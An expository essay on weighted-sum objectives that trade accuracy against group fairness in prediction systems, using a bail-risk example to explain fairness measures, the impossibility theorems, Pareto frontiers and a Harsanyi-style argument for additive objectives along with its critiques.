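# Weighted sums of accuracy and fairness as the objective of a prediction system

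## What a weighted-sum objective is and why the measures conflict

A weighted-sum objective rates a prediction system by a single number. The designer measures how accurate the system is and how differently it treats two or more groups of people, multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, and adds the results. Engineers use such sums to choose among candidate models. Philosophers are also interested in them because the weights determine how much accuracy a designer will give up for a given gain in fairness.

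Suppose a court uses a program to predict whether a defendant will reoffend if the judge grants bail. Some of its predictions will be wrong. It may also put a "high risk" flag on harmless defendants more often in one group than in another. The designer scores each candidate program by

error + λ × gap

Here the error is the share of wrong predictions. The gap is the absolute difference between two groups on some rate, in this case the share of harmless defendants who get the flag. λ (lambda) is the weight on the gap, and a lower score is better. With λ = 0.08, ten points of gap add as much to the score as 0.8 points of error, so the designer would give up at most 0.8 percentage points of accuracy for a 10-point cut in the gap. A program with 14% error and a 15-point gap scores 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.152. A second program with a 5-point gap scores better if its error is below 14.8%. In a court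 that hears 10,000 defendants a year, an extra 0.8 points of error means 80 more wrong predictions. At λ = 0 the gap has no effect on the score, and at a very large λ the designer will accept almost any number of mistakes to eliminate the gap.

Objectives of this form are common in practice. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observed that almost all methods for correcting unfairness during training minimise one. Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit, can train a grid of models and keep the one that "minimizes a weighted sum of the error rate and constraint violation", where the violation is the amount by which a model misses the chosen fairness condition. AIF360, another toolkit, uses the same rule, but the user sets a weight c on the violation and the error rate gets 1 − c, so λ = c/(1 − c). Setting c = 0.5 therefore gives λ = 1, which counts a point of gap as much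 as a point of error, while λ = 0.08 requires c to be about 0.074.

### Accuracy and group fairness

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney 2025) defines a prediction algorithm as a function that takes a list of facts about a case and returns a probability for each possible outcome. A court also needs a label, so somebody sets a threshold, such as one half, and everyone with a predicted risk above it counts as high risk. Some of the measures below apply to the probabilities and some to the labels.

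The accuracy of labels is the share that turn out right. This measure is too crude for probabilities, because forecasts of 51% and 99% produce the same label. Kinney measures the accuracy of probabilities as the expected value of a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns points to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects more points from forecasting 70% than from forecasting any other number.

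The Brier score is the usual example. It is the sum of the squared differences between each possible outcome's forecast probability and its result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, with a minus sign in front so that higher is better. A forecast of 0.7 that a defendant will reoffend scores −0.18 if the defendant reoffends and −0.98 if not. If the real chance is 70%, this forecast averages −0.42, while a forecast of 1 scores 0 or −2 and averages −0.60. Some writers drop the minus sign and minimise the score, and some count only one of the two outcomes, which halves the figure.

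Most group fairness measures are calculated from a confusion table, which sorts people by what the program predicted and what then happened. Here is one for the bail program, with invented figures for 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Reoffend, flagged | Reoffend, not flagged | Do not reoffend, flagged | Do not reoffend, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
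| Group B | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The program predicts wrongly for 280 of the 2,000 people, an error rate of 14%. The group measures follow from the same eight numbers.

| Measure | Definition | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged, out of everyone | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
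| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged, out of those who do not reoffend | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| False negative rate (FNR) | not flagged, out of those who reoffend | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | reoffend, out of those flagged | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| False omission rate | reoffend, out of those not flagged | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

"Positive" here means only that the person has the predicted outcome, even if that outcome is unwelcome. In lending, the positive outcome is often a welcome one. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider a bank that must grant or refuse a loan before it knows who will repay, and they count repayment as the positive outcome. A false negative is then a creditworthy applicant whom the bank turned away, so the false negatives are the applicants with a grievance.

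Equal selection rates are called "demographic parity" or "statistical parity", equal false negative rates "equal opportunity", equality of both error rates "equalised odds" or "error rate balance", and equal positive predictive values "predictive parity". A harmless defendant in group A can fairly complain of being four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless defendant in group B. A judge may worry instead that "high risk" means an 80% chance of reoffending in one group and 50% in the other. Equal selection rates make most sense in hiring or admissions, where the law may call for proportional shares. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found them hard to justify for predicting reoffending and set them aside.

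Calibration is similar to predictive parity, but it applies to the predicted probabilities. Of the people the program gives a 30% risk, 30% should reoffend, and this should hold in each group separately. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that if it doesn't, a judge has an incentive to treat defendants with the same score differently by group. Calibrated probabilities can still violate predictive parity once a threshold is used to flag people. If the flagged members of group A mostly have a risk near 90% and those of group B a risk near 60%, a flagged person in group A is more likely to reoffend than one in group B, even though the probabilities are calibrated.

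### Why the measures conflict

The bail program misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged defendants are equally likely to reoffend in either group. Its false positive rates are still far apart, and it is arithmetically impossible to bring them together without changing the predictive values or the miss rates.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN future reoffenders, and the program flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. If a share PPV of all flagged people are true positives, then every true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

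FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With PPV = 0.8 and FNR = 0.2, the last two factors come to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in both groups. A base rate of 0.5 multiplies that by 1, and a base rate of 0.2 multiplies it by one quarter, so the false positive rates have to be 20% and 5%, respectively.

The designer can close the gap by giving up one of the other equalities. One way is to flag fewer people in group A until its false positive rate is also 5%. If flagged people in group A must still have an 80% chance of reoffending, the identity implies a false negative rate of 80%, so the program misses 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Another way is to flag more people in group B until its false positive rate reaches 20%, while keeping its false negative rate at 20%. A flagged person in group B then has a 50% chance of reoffending. This second program flags 120 more people in group B who would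 not reoffend, helps nobody in group A, and raises the overall error from 14% to 20%. Under the objective above, a designer would choose it over the original only if λ were greater than 0.4.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for probabilities. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome ("balance for the positive class"), and the same equality among people who do not ("balance for the negative class"). All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

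The bail figures can be used to prove this. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who will reoffend. Let x be the average score of those who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. So for every 100 members of group A, 50x + 50y = 50, and for every 100 members of group B, 80x + 20y = 20. Only x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy both equations, which means the program must predict every case perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The simplest gives everyone the base rate as their score, which passes all three tests but doesn't help the judge tell defendants apart.

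When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity also conflicts with the other measures. A calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, so the groups' average scores differ too. Parity also conflicts with the two balance conditions taken together, unless the score carries no information about the outcome. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits earlier work with the general statement that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible. The same conflicts arise outside machine learning. A judge who estimates risk by eye faces them, as Raghavan stresses in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, and so does anyone who predicts creditworthiness or fitness for a job across groups with different base rates.

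However, a designer who puts weights on gaps does not require exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that as violations of their three conditions approach zero, the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction. As stated, this approximate theorem gives no bound on how small the violations must be before the restriction matters. Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, use this leeway. Their method takes a finished model's scores and moves some people into higher or lower score bands, while capping each of three violations (demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity). In their experiments, all three improved at once with little loss of performance.

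How much unfairness has to remain is a question that Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer exactly for one class of systems, those whose scores are calibrated over the population as a whole. They take two quantities. Imbalance is the difference in average score between the groups among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference in outcomes between the groups among people with the same score. Each counts for more where many people are concerned and both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome the two always obey

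imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

The mean squared error is the one-outcome Brier score without its minus sign. The last term is group A's share of people with the outcome minus its share of people without it, and it is zero exactly when base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The impossibility theorem follows because the left side can be zero only if the error is zero or the base rates are equal.

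They also give a version for labels, which can be applied to the bail table. The original program has a total of 0.039, with 0.016 from the gap in false positive rates and 0.023 from the gap in false omission rates. Equalising the error rates at 20%, as the second program does, shifts all the unfairness to the two predictive measures and raises the total to 0.050. Elzayn and Goldin saw the same pattern on records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. As they raised the penalty λ on one kind of imbalance, that imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total rose. A designer who puts a single gap into the objective should expect the other gaps to change, often for the worse.

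From this identity Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because better prediction shrinks the total. That seems right for a designer who can get better data, but the trade-off that λ governs remains. With the data fixed, reducing one particular gap may still mean making more mistakes, as it did for the second bail program. The total is also a net figure, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other. Elzayn and Goldin say that such offsets need not be ethically acceptable.

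The conflict is strongest for yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin construct a counterexample in which the outcome can be any number between 0 and 1 and the predictor learns only whether it lies in the upper or the lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. If one group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, and membership is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, the prediction is calibrated and balanced for both groups, even though it is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ. Bail, lending and hiring systems mostly predict yes-or-no outcomes, so this exception rarely applies in practice.

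### The frontier and the choice it leaves

Even where the measures conflict, a designer can discard some models without weighing one measure against the other. A bail program with 16% error and a 15-point gap can be discarded because the original program has the same gap and only 14% error. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and a model is Pareto-optimal if no available model dominates it. Neither the original program nor the equalised one (20% error, no gap) dominates the other, because the original has less error and the equalised one has a smaller gap. The scores of all the Pareto-optimal models, plotted together, form the frontier. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), for instance, draws it as the pairs of accuracy and absolute disparity that no other achievable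 pair dominates.

The frontier depends on which models or decision rules count as "available". Wei and Niethammer trace it for neural networks that they can train. Wilms and Heitz work it out over every possible decision rule that uses the given information about a person. They find that the position of this second frontier depends on the population, the fairness measure, and what the decision-maker and the people affected stand to gain or lose, regardless of the technique the engineers use. A model on the frontier for trainable networks may fall well short of the frontier for all possible rules.

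Scalarisation means combining several measures into one number that a computer can minimise. Its simplest form is the weighted sum, or "linear scalarisation". If both weights are positive, the model with the lowest sum is always on the Pareto frontier, because any model that beat it on one measure and matched it on the other would have a lower sum. But Wei and Niethammer warn that some models on the frontier may not minimise the sum for any choice of weights.

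Computing the frontier does not determine which program on it a court should use. A weighted sum selects one by formula, but whether a designer should choose that way is open to argument. Kinney uses a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 to argue that the overall value of a prediction algorithm must be a weighted sum of utilities of the separate measures. If each term in the sum depends on only one measure, however, cutting the gap from 15 points to 5 has the same value whether the error is 5% or 30%, and some designers will think that value should depend on the error. A designer who accepts the weighted sum must still justify setting λ at, say, 0.08 rather than above 0.4, where the court would switch to the other program.

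## The argument that the overall objective must be a sum

Kinney's argument for a weighted sum adapts a theorem from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem concerns a society whose members all rank risky prospects by expected utility, and a planner who ranks prospects the same way on society's behalf. If the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. Kinney's version replaces the members with measures.

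### The premises

In the bail example, with error and the gap in false positive rates as the two measures, every program has a pair of values, such as 14% error and a 15-point gap. With more measures, the pair becomes a longer list, or vector. Each measure has a utility, a function that scores how good each value of that measure is, considered alone. The utility must rise as the measure improves, but it need not be a straight line. A designer who finds a 2-point gap barely worse than none, and a 20-point gap intolerable, has a curved utility for the gap.

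Kinney next imagines one evaluator for each measure, who cares only about that measure. The evaluators compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over vectors. Real designers face such lotteries. A court, for example, knows how a program scored on past cases but not what its error and gap will be next year. Each evaluator prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible value by its probability and adding the results.

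Two premises concern the overall rating of a program, which Kinney writes as Overall. One is that it also works by expected value, so that one lottery is better than another if its expected Overall is higher. The other is Pareto indifference, his condition D: if every evaluator is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall rating must rank them equal. From these he derives

Overall = α + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

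Each u is the utility of one measure, each w is a fixed weight, and α is a constant that does not affect any comparison. The court's score, error + λ × gap, is the special case with two measures and linear utilities, with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

### A proof for two measures

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem for two people using little more than coin tosses, and the same method works for two measures. To apply it, we compare two lotteries, in each of which the court tosses a coin to decide which program to adopt.

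| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 10% error, 5-point gap | 20% error, 15-point gap |
| Second lottery | 10% error, 15-point gap | 20% error, 5-point gap |

Both lotteries give an even chance of 10% or 20% error, so the error evaluator is indifferent. Both give an even chance of a 5-point or a 15-point gap, so the gap evaluator is indifferent too. By Pareto indifference the two lotteries must have the same expected overall rating. Write V(e, g) for the overall rating of a program with error e and gap g. Then

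½V(10, 5) + ½V(20, 15) = ½V(10, 15) + ½V(20, 5)

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives V(10, 5) − V(10, 15) = V(20, 5) − V(20, 15). Cutting the gap from 15 points to 5 is worth the same at 10% error as at 20%. The argument works for any other values of e and g in place of 10 and 5, so

V(e, g) = V(e, 15) + V(20, g) − V(20, 15)

The first term varies only with the error and the second only with the gap, which makes V a sum of two one-measure functions.

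We still have to show that these functions are the evaluators' own utilities multiplied by weights. Suppose the error evaluator is indifferent between 14% error for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of 10% error and a 40% chance of 20%. Suppose also that the gap is 15 points in every case, so the gap evaluator is indifferent too. Pareto indifference then requires the overall rating to be the same for both options, so V(14, 15) = 0.6 V(10, 15) + 0.4 V(20, 15). The error evaluator's utilities for 14%, 10% and 20% error satisfy the same equation. This reasoning applies at every level of error, so V(e, 15) is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the error evaluator's utility. The gap term works the same way, and adding the two gives the formula.

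The coin-toss argument assumes that any error can occur with any gap. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also reports a mistake in the original proof. The theorem itself is sound. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, gave a short general proof. Its main idea is that mixing two lotteries mixes their expected utilities in the same proportions, and the only functions that preserve all such mixtures are weighted sums plus a constant. Neither this proof nor the one by Kim Border that Kinney follows needs the assumption that any error can occur with any gap.

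Kinney's lotteries range over every list of real numbers, including lists that no program could produce. A program with no errors has no false positives in either group, so it cannot also have a 15-point gap between them. The theorem still holds if the designer considers only lotteries over programs that exist, but then it may not rule anything out. If there are three candidate programs and their pairs of utilities do not lie on a straight line, some choice of α and two weights exactly reproduces any overall ratings the designer gives them. The sum restricts the ratings only when there is a fourth program, or when the designer is willing to rate imaginary ones.

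Kinney's version also needs a small technical correction. He allows every probability distribution, and some of his utilities have no upper limit, so a lottery's expected utility may be infinite or undefined. Considering only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes avoids this problem.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives only the form of the objective, and Kinney leaves the weights and the shapes of the utilities to moral and political deliberation. The shapes can matter as much as the weights. If the utility of a gap is minus its square, reducing the gap from 15 percentage points to 5 adds 0.02 to the utility, and reducing it from 5 to zero adds 0.0025. The first reduction is twice as large but adds eight times as much utility, and no single λ on the gap itself can reproduce that.

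Kinney introduces these utilities as the strength of the designer's preferences over the values of a measure, but in the proof they describe choices between gambles, and the two can differ. A designer might think every extra point of gap equally bad and still prefer a certain 10-point gap to a coin toss between 5 and 15. Strength of preference is then a straight-line function of the gap, but the utility in the theorem is a curve. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss the same difficulty, which the economist Amartya Sen raised against Harsanyi: a sum of people's utilities is a sum of their well-being only if utility is a straight-line function of well-being. To use the theorem, a designer should therefore find the shape of each utility by asking about gambles, or else argue that strength of preference gives the same shape.

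The weights may also change when the utilities do. Coulhon and Mongin stress that Harsanyi's theorem covers one fixed set of utilities at a time. If a court revises its view of how bad large gaps are, the new objective must still be a weighted sum, but its weights can differ from the old ones. Coulhon and Mongin prove a stronger theorem in which the weights stay the same for every set of utilities. That theorem needs an extra condition connecting the planner's judgements across different sets, and Kinney assumes no such condition.

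Pareto indifference does not even determine the signs of the weights. The condition allows an objective that subtracts the gap evaluator's utility, and so rewards large gaps, or one that gives fairness no weight. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato explains what stronger conditions add, drawing on work by the economist John Weymark.

| Condition on the overall rating | Weights in the sum |
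|---|---|
| Pareto indifference: two lotteries are equally good if every evaluator is indifferent | any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto: a lottery is at least as good if every evaluator finds it at least as good | zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto: semistrong Pareto, and the lottery is strictly better if at least one evaluator strictly prefers it | all positive |

A designer needs strong Pareto to be sure that reducing a gap always counts in a program's favour. Strong Pareto implies Pareto indifference, so there is no need to assume both. In his worked example, Kinney stipulates that the weights are positive.

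The weights are unique, apart from a common multiplier, if for each evaluator there are two lotteries that differ in value for that evaluator alone. This condition fails, for example, if a designer includes both the error rate and the share of correct predictions, with linear utilities, because any two programs that differ on one measure also differ on the other. The theorem then determines the combined effect of the two measures but not how to divide it between their weights.

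### Weak Pareto also leads to a sum

Kinney says that his conclusion depends on choosing Pareto indifference over another plausible condition, weak Pareto. Under weak Pareto, one lottery must be better overall than another if every evaluator strictly prefers it. Citing a 1993 paper by Weymark, he writes that an objective satisfying weak Pareto need not be a weighted sum, and that one can consistently accept weak Pareto and reject Pareto indifference.

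That is true in general but false in Kinney's setting. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, show that weak Pareto gives a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, if the evaluators have "minimum agreement". This means that there is at least one pair of lotteries that every evaluator ranks the same way. Kinney's setting always has minimum agreement, because every utility rises with its measure and all the measures can improve together. For example, both evaluators prefer 10% error with a 5-point gap to 20% error with a 15-point gap. De Meyer and Mongin report that Weymark's results on weak Pareto were identical to theirs, and Weymark (1995), in *Further remarks on Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle*, later established weak Pareto versions for more general sets of alternatives.

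One such pair is enough. Suppose both evaluators are indifferent between lotteries P and Q, but the overall rating of Q is 0.10 higher. Scale the rating so that the good program just mentioned scores 1 more than the bad one. Now mix a 5% chance of the good program into P, and a 5% chance of the bad program into Q. Both evaluators strictly prefer the mixture with P, but the overall rating is still higher for the mixture with Q, by 0.95 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.045. This violates weak Pareto. The same argument works for a smaller lead if the chance mixed in is small enough, so the overall rating cannot differ between P and Q. Weak Pareto therefore implies Pareto indifference here, and the sum follows.

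De Meyer and Mongin use geometry, which also gives the signs. For each pair of lotteries, plot the change in the error evaluator's utility, the change in the gap evaluator's utility and the change in the overall rating as a point in three-dimensional space. These points, together with all their multiples, fill a flat region through the origin, which may be a line, a plane or the whole space. Weak Pareto keeps the region out of one corner, where both evaluators gain and the overall rating does not. A flat region that misses this corner must lie in a plane that also misses it, and such a plane has an equation of the form

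a × (change in overall) = b × (change in u₁) + c × (change in u₂)

where a, b and c are zero or positive and at least one is not zero. If a were zero, a change that helped both evaluators would make the left side zero and the right side positive. So a is positive, and dividing by it gives the weights b/a and c/a.

The argument fails without minimum agreement. Suppose one evaluator wants the court to release more defendants and the other wants it to release fewer. No lottery is better than another for both, so weak Pareto never applies, and the overall rating could depend on something unrelated to either evaluator's concern. Accuracy and fairness measures may conflict along the frontier, but they satisfy minimum agreement because a bad enough program is worse on all of them.

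Kinney's conclusion is therefore harder to avoid than he suggests. A designer who wants an objective of another form has to reject weak Pareto for lotteries as well, or give up expected utility. A designer who rejects weak Pareto for lotteries can still prefer any program that is certain to be better on every measure. For example, if both utilities run from 0 to 1, an objective that multiplies them is not a sum, but it never gives a higher rating to a program that is worse on both.

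### Whether measures can be treated like people

Kinney defends Pareto indifference by an analogy with a group of people. If each person thinks two lotteries are equally good before knowing the result, and the group treats everyone's interests as equally important, the group should also consider the lotteries equally good. He calls this "ex ante egalitarianism", where "ex ante" means before the uncertainty is resolved.

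*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) rejects this kind of reasoning even for people. In its main example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, which has a utility of 0.8. The other leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the lucky one. Each child's expected utility is 0.8 with the first medicine and 0.825 with the second, so a principle based only on each child's prospects favours the second. But Teresa cares about the worse-off child, so she would choose the first medicine if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, and also if she knew it would be Adam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that when she would make the same choice whatever she learned, she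 should make it now. They call this the Principle of Full Information.

As they tell it, the story is a counterexample to weak Pareto. If we lower the utility of the severe impairment to 0.6, it becomes a counterexample to Pareto indifference, since each child's expected utility is then 0.8 with either medicine, while Teresa has even more reason to prefer the first. They also note the connection with Harsanyi's theorem, whose fixed weights rule out giving extra weight to people who are badly off. Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, calls this indifference to how utilities are distributed the most disturbing feature of utilitarianism.

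Kinney concedes that this is a good objection when the utilities belong to real people, because a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. He denies that it is a good objection for measures, because his evaluators are imaginary and we would think a real person who cared only about a single fairness measure "viciously myopic". Accepting a larger gap in exchange for fewer mistakes does not wrong the imaginary evaluator who cares only about the gap.

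This seems right, but it also removes his reason for Pareto indifference. He held that the objective should be indifferent whenever the evaluators all are, because they deserve equal consideration. If they have no claim to fair treatment, they have no claim to equal consideration either. In any case, Pareto indifference does not guarantee equal consideration, since an objective that ignores fairness altogether satisfies it.

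Their agreement is weak evidence for another reason. Mongin (2016) argues that unanimous preferences have no normative standing when people hold them for different reasons, which he calls "spurious unanimity". His main examples concern people choosing under uncertainty, but his argument also applies here. In the coin-toss table, the error evaluator is indifferent because each error has the same chance across the options, and the gap evaluator is indifferent because each gap does. Neither has considered whether it matters that a high error and a large gap occur together.

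The objection doesn't depend on there being separate persons. The Principle of Full Information is a claim about rational choice, and persons are needed only to explain why Teresa prefers the equal outcome. Suppose a designer prefers a program with utilities of 0.8 for error and 0.8 for the gap to either of two lopsided programs, one with 1 for error and 0.6 for the gap and the other with the reverse. If the designer must choose between the balanced program and a fair coin toss between the lopsided ones, the designer knows that the balanced program will be better whichever way the coin lands. Both evaluators are indifferent, because each has an expected utility of 0.8 either way, so a designer who picks the balanced program violates Pareto indifference. To rule this out, Kinney would have to show that no reasonable designer prefers balance among measures, and the fact that measures are not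 people doesn't show that.

He describes the worry as one lottery carrying a risk of a very unfair or very inaccurate outcome. An evaluator's expected utility already accounts for that risk. For example, a gap evaluator who dreads large gaps has a utility that falls steeply when the gap is large. The disagreement is therefore about combinations of values across measures, rather than that risk by itself.

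A better defence of Pareto indifference would drop the imaginary voters and appeal to what the designer cares about. Some designers may care only about how likely each measure's values are, and not about which values occur together, a condition decision analysts call additive independence. For those designers a weighted sum is correct, provided that each utility matches their attitude to risk on that measure. But this defence justifies the sum only for such designers, whereas Kinney holds that the linear form "should not be up for debate".

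If the overall rating only roughly satisfies the condition, a weighted sum can still approximate it. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if the overall rating never puts one lottery more than ε above another that every evaluator finds at least as good, then some weighted sum is within ε/2 of the overall rating everywhere. This bound is large for the rating that multiplies two utilities between 0 and 1. A coin toss between a program that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both has an expected rating of 0.5, while a toss between two programs that are each best on one measure and worst on the other has an expected rating of 0. Both evaluators are indifferent between these tosses, so ε is 0.5, and even the closest weighted sum is off by 0.25 in places. But if the product makes up only a tenth of the rating and the rest is a sum, the error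 is at most 0.025, which may be less than the uncertainty in the measures.

### Why the overall rating should obey expected utility

Pareto indifference implies a sum only when combined with the other premise. Suppose a designer rates each lottery by multiplying the evaluators' expected utilities for it. If every evaluator is indifferent between two lotteries, the two products are equal, so this rule satisfies Pareto indifference. It isn't a sum, because it does not rate lotteries by the expected value of anything.

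Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list four axioms behind expected utility. Completeness means that of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others does not change which of them is better. Continuity means that any prospect, however good or bad, can be offset if its probability is small enough. A designer who thinks no gain in accuracy could justify a certain gap may reject continuity, and a fixed finite weight cannot represent that view.

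Independence is the most disputed of the four, but the multiplying rule shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose one program has utilities of 1 for error and 0 for the gap, a second has 0 and 1, and a third has 0.4 for both. The rule gives them ratings of 0, 0 and 0.16. A coin toss between the first two has expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25. The designer would choose the toss over the third program, knowing that it will select a program with a lower rating.

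The Principle of Full Information forbids this choice. It is weaker than expected utility, since it covers only cases where the designer would rank the two options the same way whatever happened. Yet Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve report that Fleurbaey proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem with a dominance principle of this kind in place of expected utility. Zuber similarly finds that, for a wide class of preferences under uncertainty, consistent aggregation is impossible unless the individuals and the decision-maker all maximise expected utility and share beliefs. Kinney's evaluators share beliefs because the designer supplies the probabilities. So a designer who keeps Pareto indifference gains little by giving up expected utility, and Pareto indifference is the more doubtful of the two premises.

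One objection to independence does bear on fairness. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to a benefit, it can be better to toss a coin for it than to simply give it to one of them. Suppose one bail program has false positive rates of 20% in group A and 10% in group B, a second has the reverse, and their errors are equal. Both have a 10-point gap between the groups. A court might think it fairer to toss a coin between the programs than to pick one, but the vector of measures is the same whichever program is used, so the coin toss doesn't change the expected overall rating.

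To respect this thought without giving up rational choice, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve suggest that the description of each outcome can include the chance each person had of doing better. The court could likewise add a measure of how evenly the choice of program spread the chances between the groups. It could then still maximize expected utility, but with a longer list of measures. Tossing a separate coin for each defendant is a different policy. Over many defendants, it brings the false positive rate to about 15% in both groups, so it amounts to a new program with almost no gap.

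### Letting utilities depend on several measures

Kinney admits that people may care about how measures interact. For instance, a fairness measure might be especially important when accuracy is low. He replies that he assumed one utility per measure only to simplify the exposition, and that the proposition holds for any set of utilities defined on the whole vector, including those that depend on several measures at once.

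The mathematics is correct, but the concession makes the theorem trivial if designers may add any interaction they like, because every objective then counts as a weighted sum. Any objective, such as the product of the error and gap utilities, can be added to the list as a further utility. The objective is then a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on the new utility and 0 on the others. It also satisfies Pareto indifference automatically, since the list now includes an evaluator who cares about exactly what the objective measures.

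Harsanyi's theorem takes the members of society as given, so a planner can't add a citizen whose utility happens to match the planner's own ranking. The designer of a prediction system, however, chooses the list of measures and utilities. The theorem therefore supports a sum only if the designer fixes the list first and has a reason for leaving other items out. If the list has one utility for each measure, that reason has to be that combinations of measures do not matter, which is the claim in dispute.

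There is a useful middle course. The designer could allow one interaction, the product of the two utilities, and exclude all others. The objective might then be

Overall = 0.5u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂

where u₁ is the utility of the error and u₂ the utility of the gap, both running from 0 to 1. Moving the gap from its worst value to its best adds 0.5 when the error is at its best and only 0.1 when it is at its worst. This is a sum of three terms, and it still excludes most possible objectives. But the value of closing the gap now depends on the error, so a single weight on the gap can no longer represent how much accuracy the designer would give up for it.

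## Testing whether a designer's trade-offs fit a sum

The objective with a product term suits a designer for whom the value of a smaller gap depends on the error. Decision analysts have developed questions for determining whether a designer needs the product term. The answers are relevant to three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Meaning | Question for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Additive ranking | A sum of utilities, one for each measure, ranks programs with known scores | Does the error you would accept for a smaller gap depend on a third measure? |
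| Additive under risk | The expected value of such a sum also ranks lotteries | If the chances of each error and each gap stay the same, does it matter which error comes with which gap? |
| Linear score | The sum uses the raw measures, as in error + λ × gap | Is a one-point cut in the gap always worth the same amount of error? |

Each claim includes the ones above it, so the linear score is the strongest. Kinney's theorem supports the first two claims if its premises hold. It does not support the linear score, because it allows utilities of any increasing shape.

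### Comparing programs with known scores

Suppose the court adds a third measure, the gap in false negative rates. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defines two measures as preferentially independent of the others if preferences among their values do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. If error and the false positive gap meet this condition, the exchange rate between them must be the same whether the false negative gap is zero or 20 points.

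The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a sum of utilities represents the ranking if there are at least three measures, every subset of them is preferentially independent of the rest, and some technical conditions hold. W. M. Gorman later showed that far fewer checks are enough. With three measures, the designer needs to check only two overlapping pairs, such as error with each of the two gaps.

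Here are four programs that a designer might compare.

| Program | Error | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14% | 15 points | 0 |
| Q | 16% | 5 points | 0 |
| R | 14% | 15 points | 20 points |
| S | 16% | 5 points | 20 points |

The designer prefers P to Q because the smaller false positive gap in Q does not seem worth two more points of error. But the designer prefers S to R. In R, people who do not reoffend are flagged more often in group A than in group B, and reoffenders go unflagged more often in group B than in group A. Both gaps favour group B, so the designer will accept more error to shrink one of them.

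In a sum, the false negative gap contributes equally to P and Q, and equally to R and S, so it cancels out of both comparisons. Both then depend only on whether 14% error with a 15-point gap is better than 16% error with a 5-point gap. The designer chose the first in one comparison and the second in the other, so no sum can reproduce both choices, whatever its weights or utility curves.

A designer who prefers less error whatever the gaps are can still fail this test. That preference shows only that one attribute is independent of the rest, which *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) describes as natural in many domains. The test requires independence of trade-offs, which is a stronger condition.

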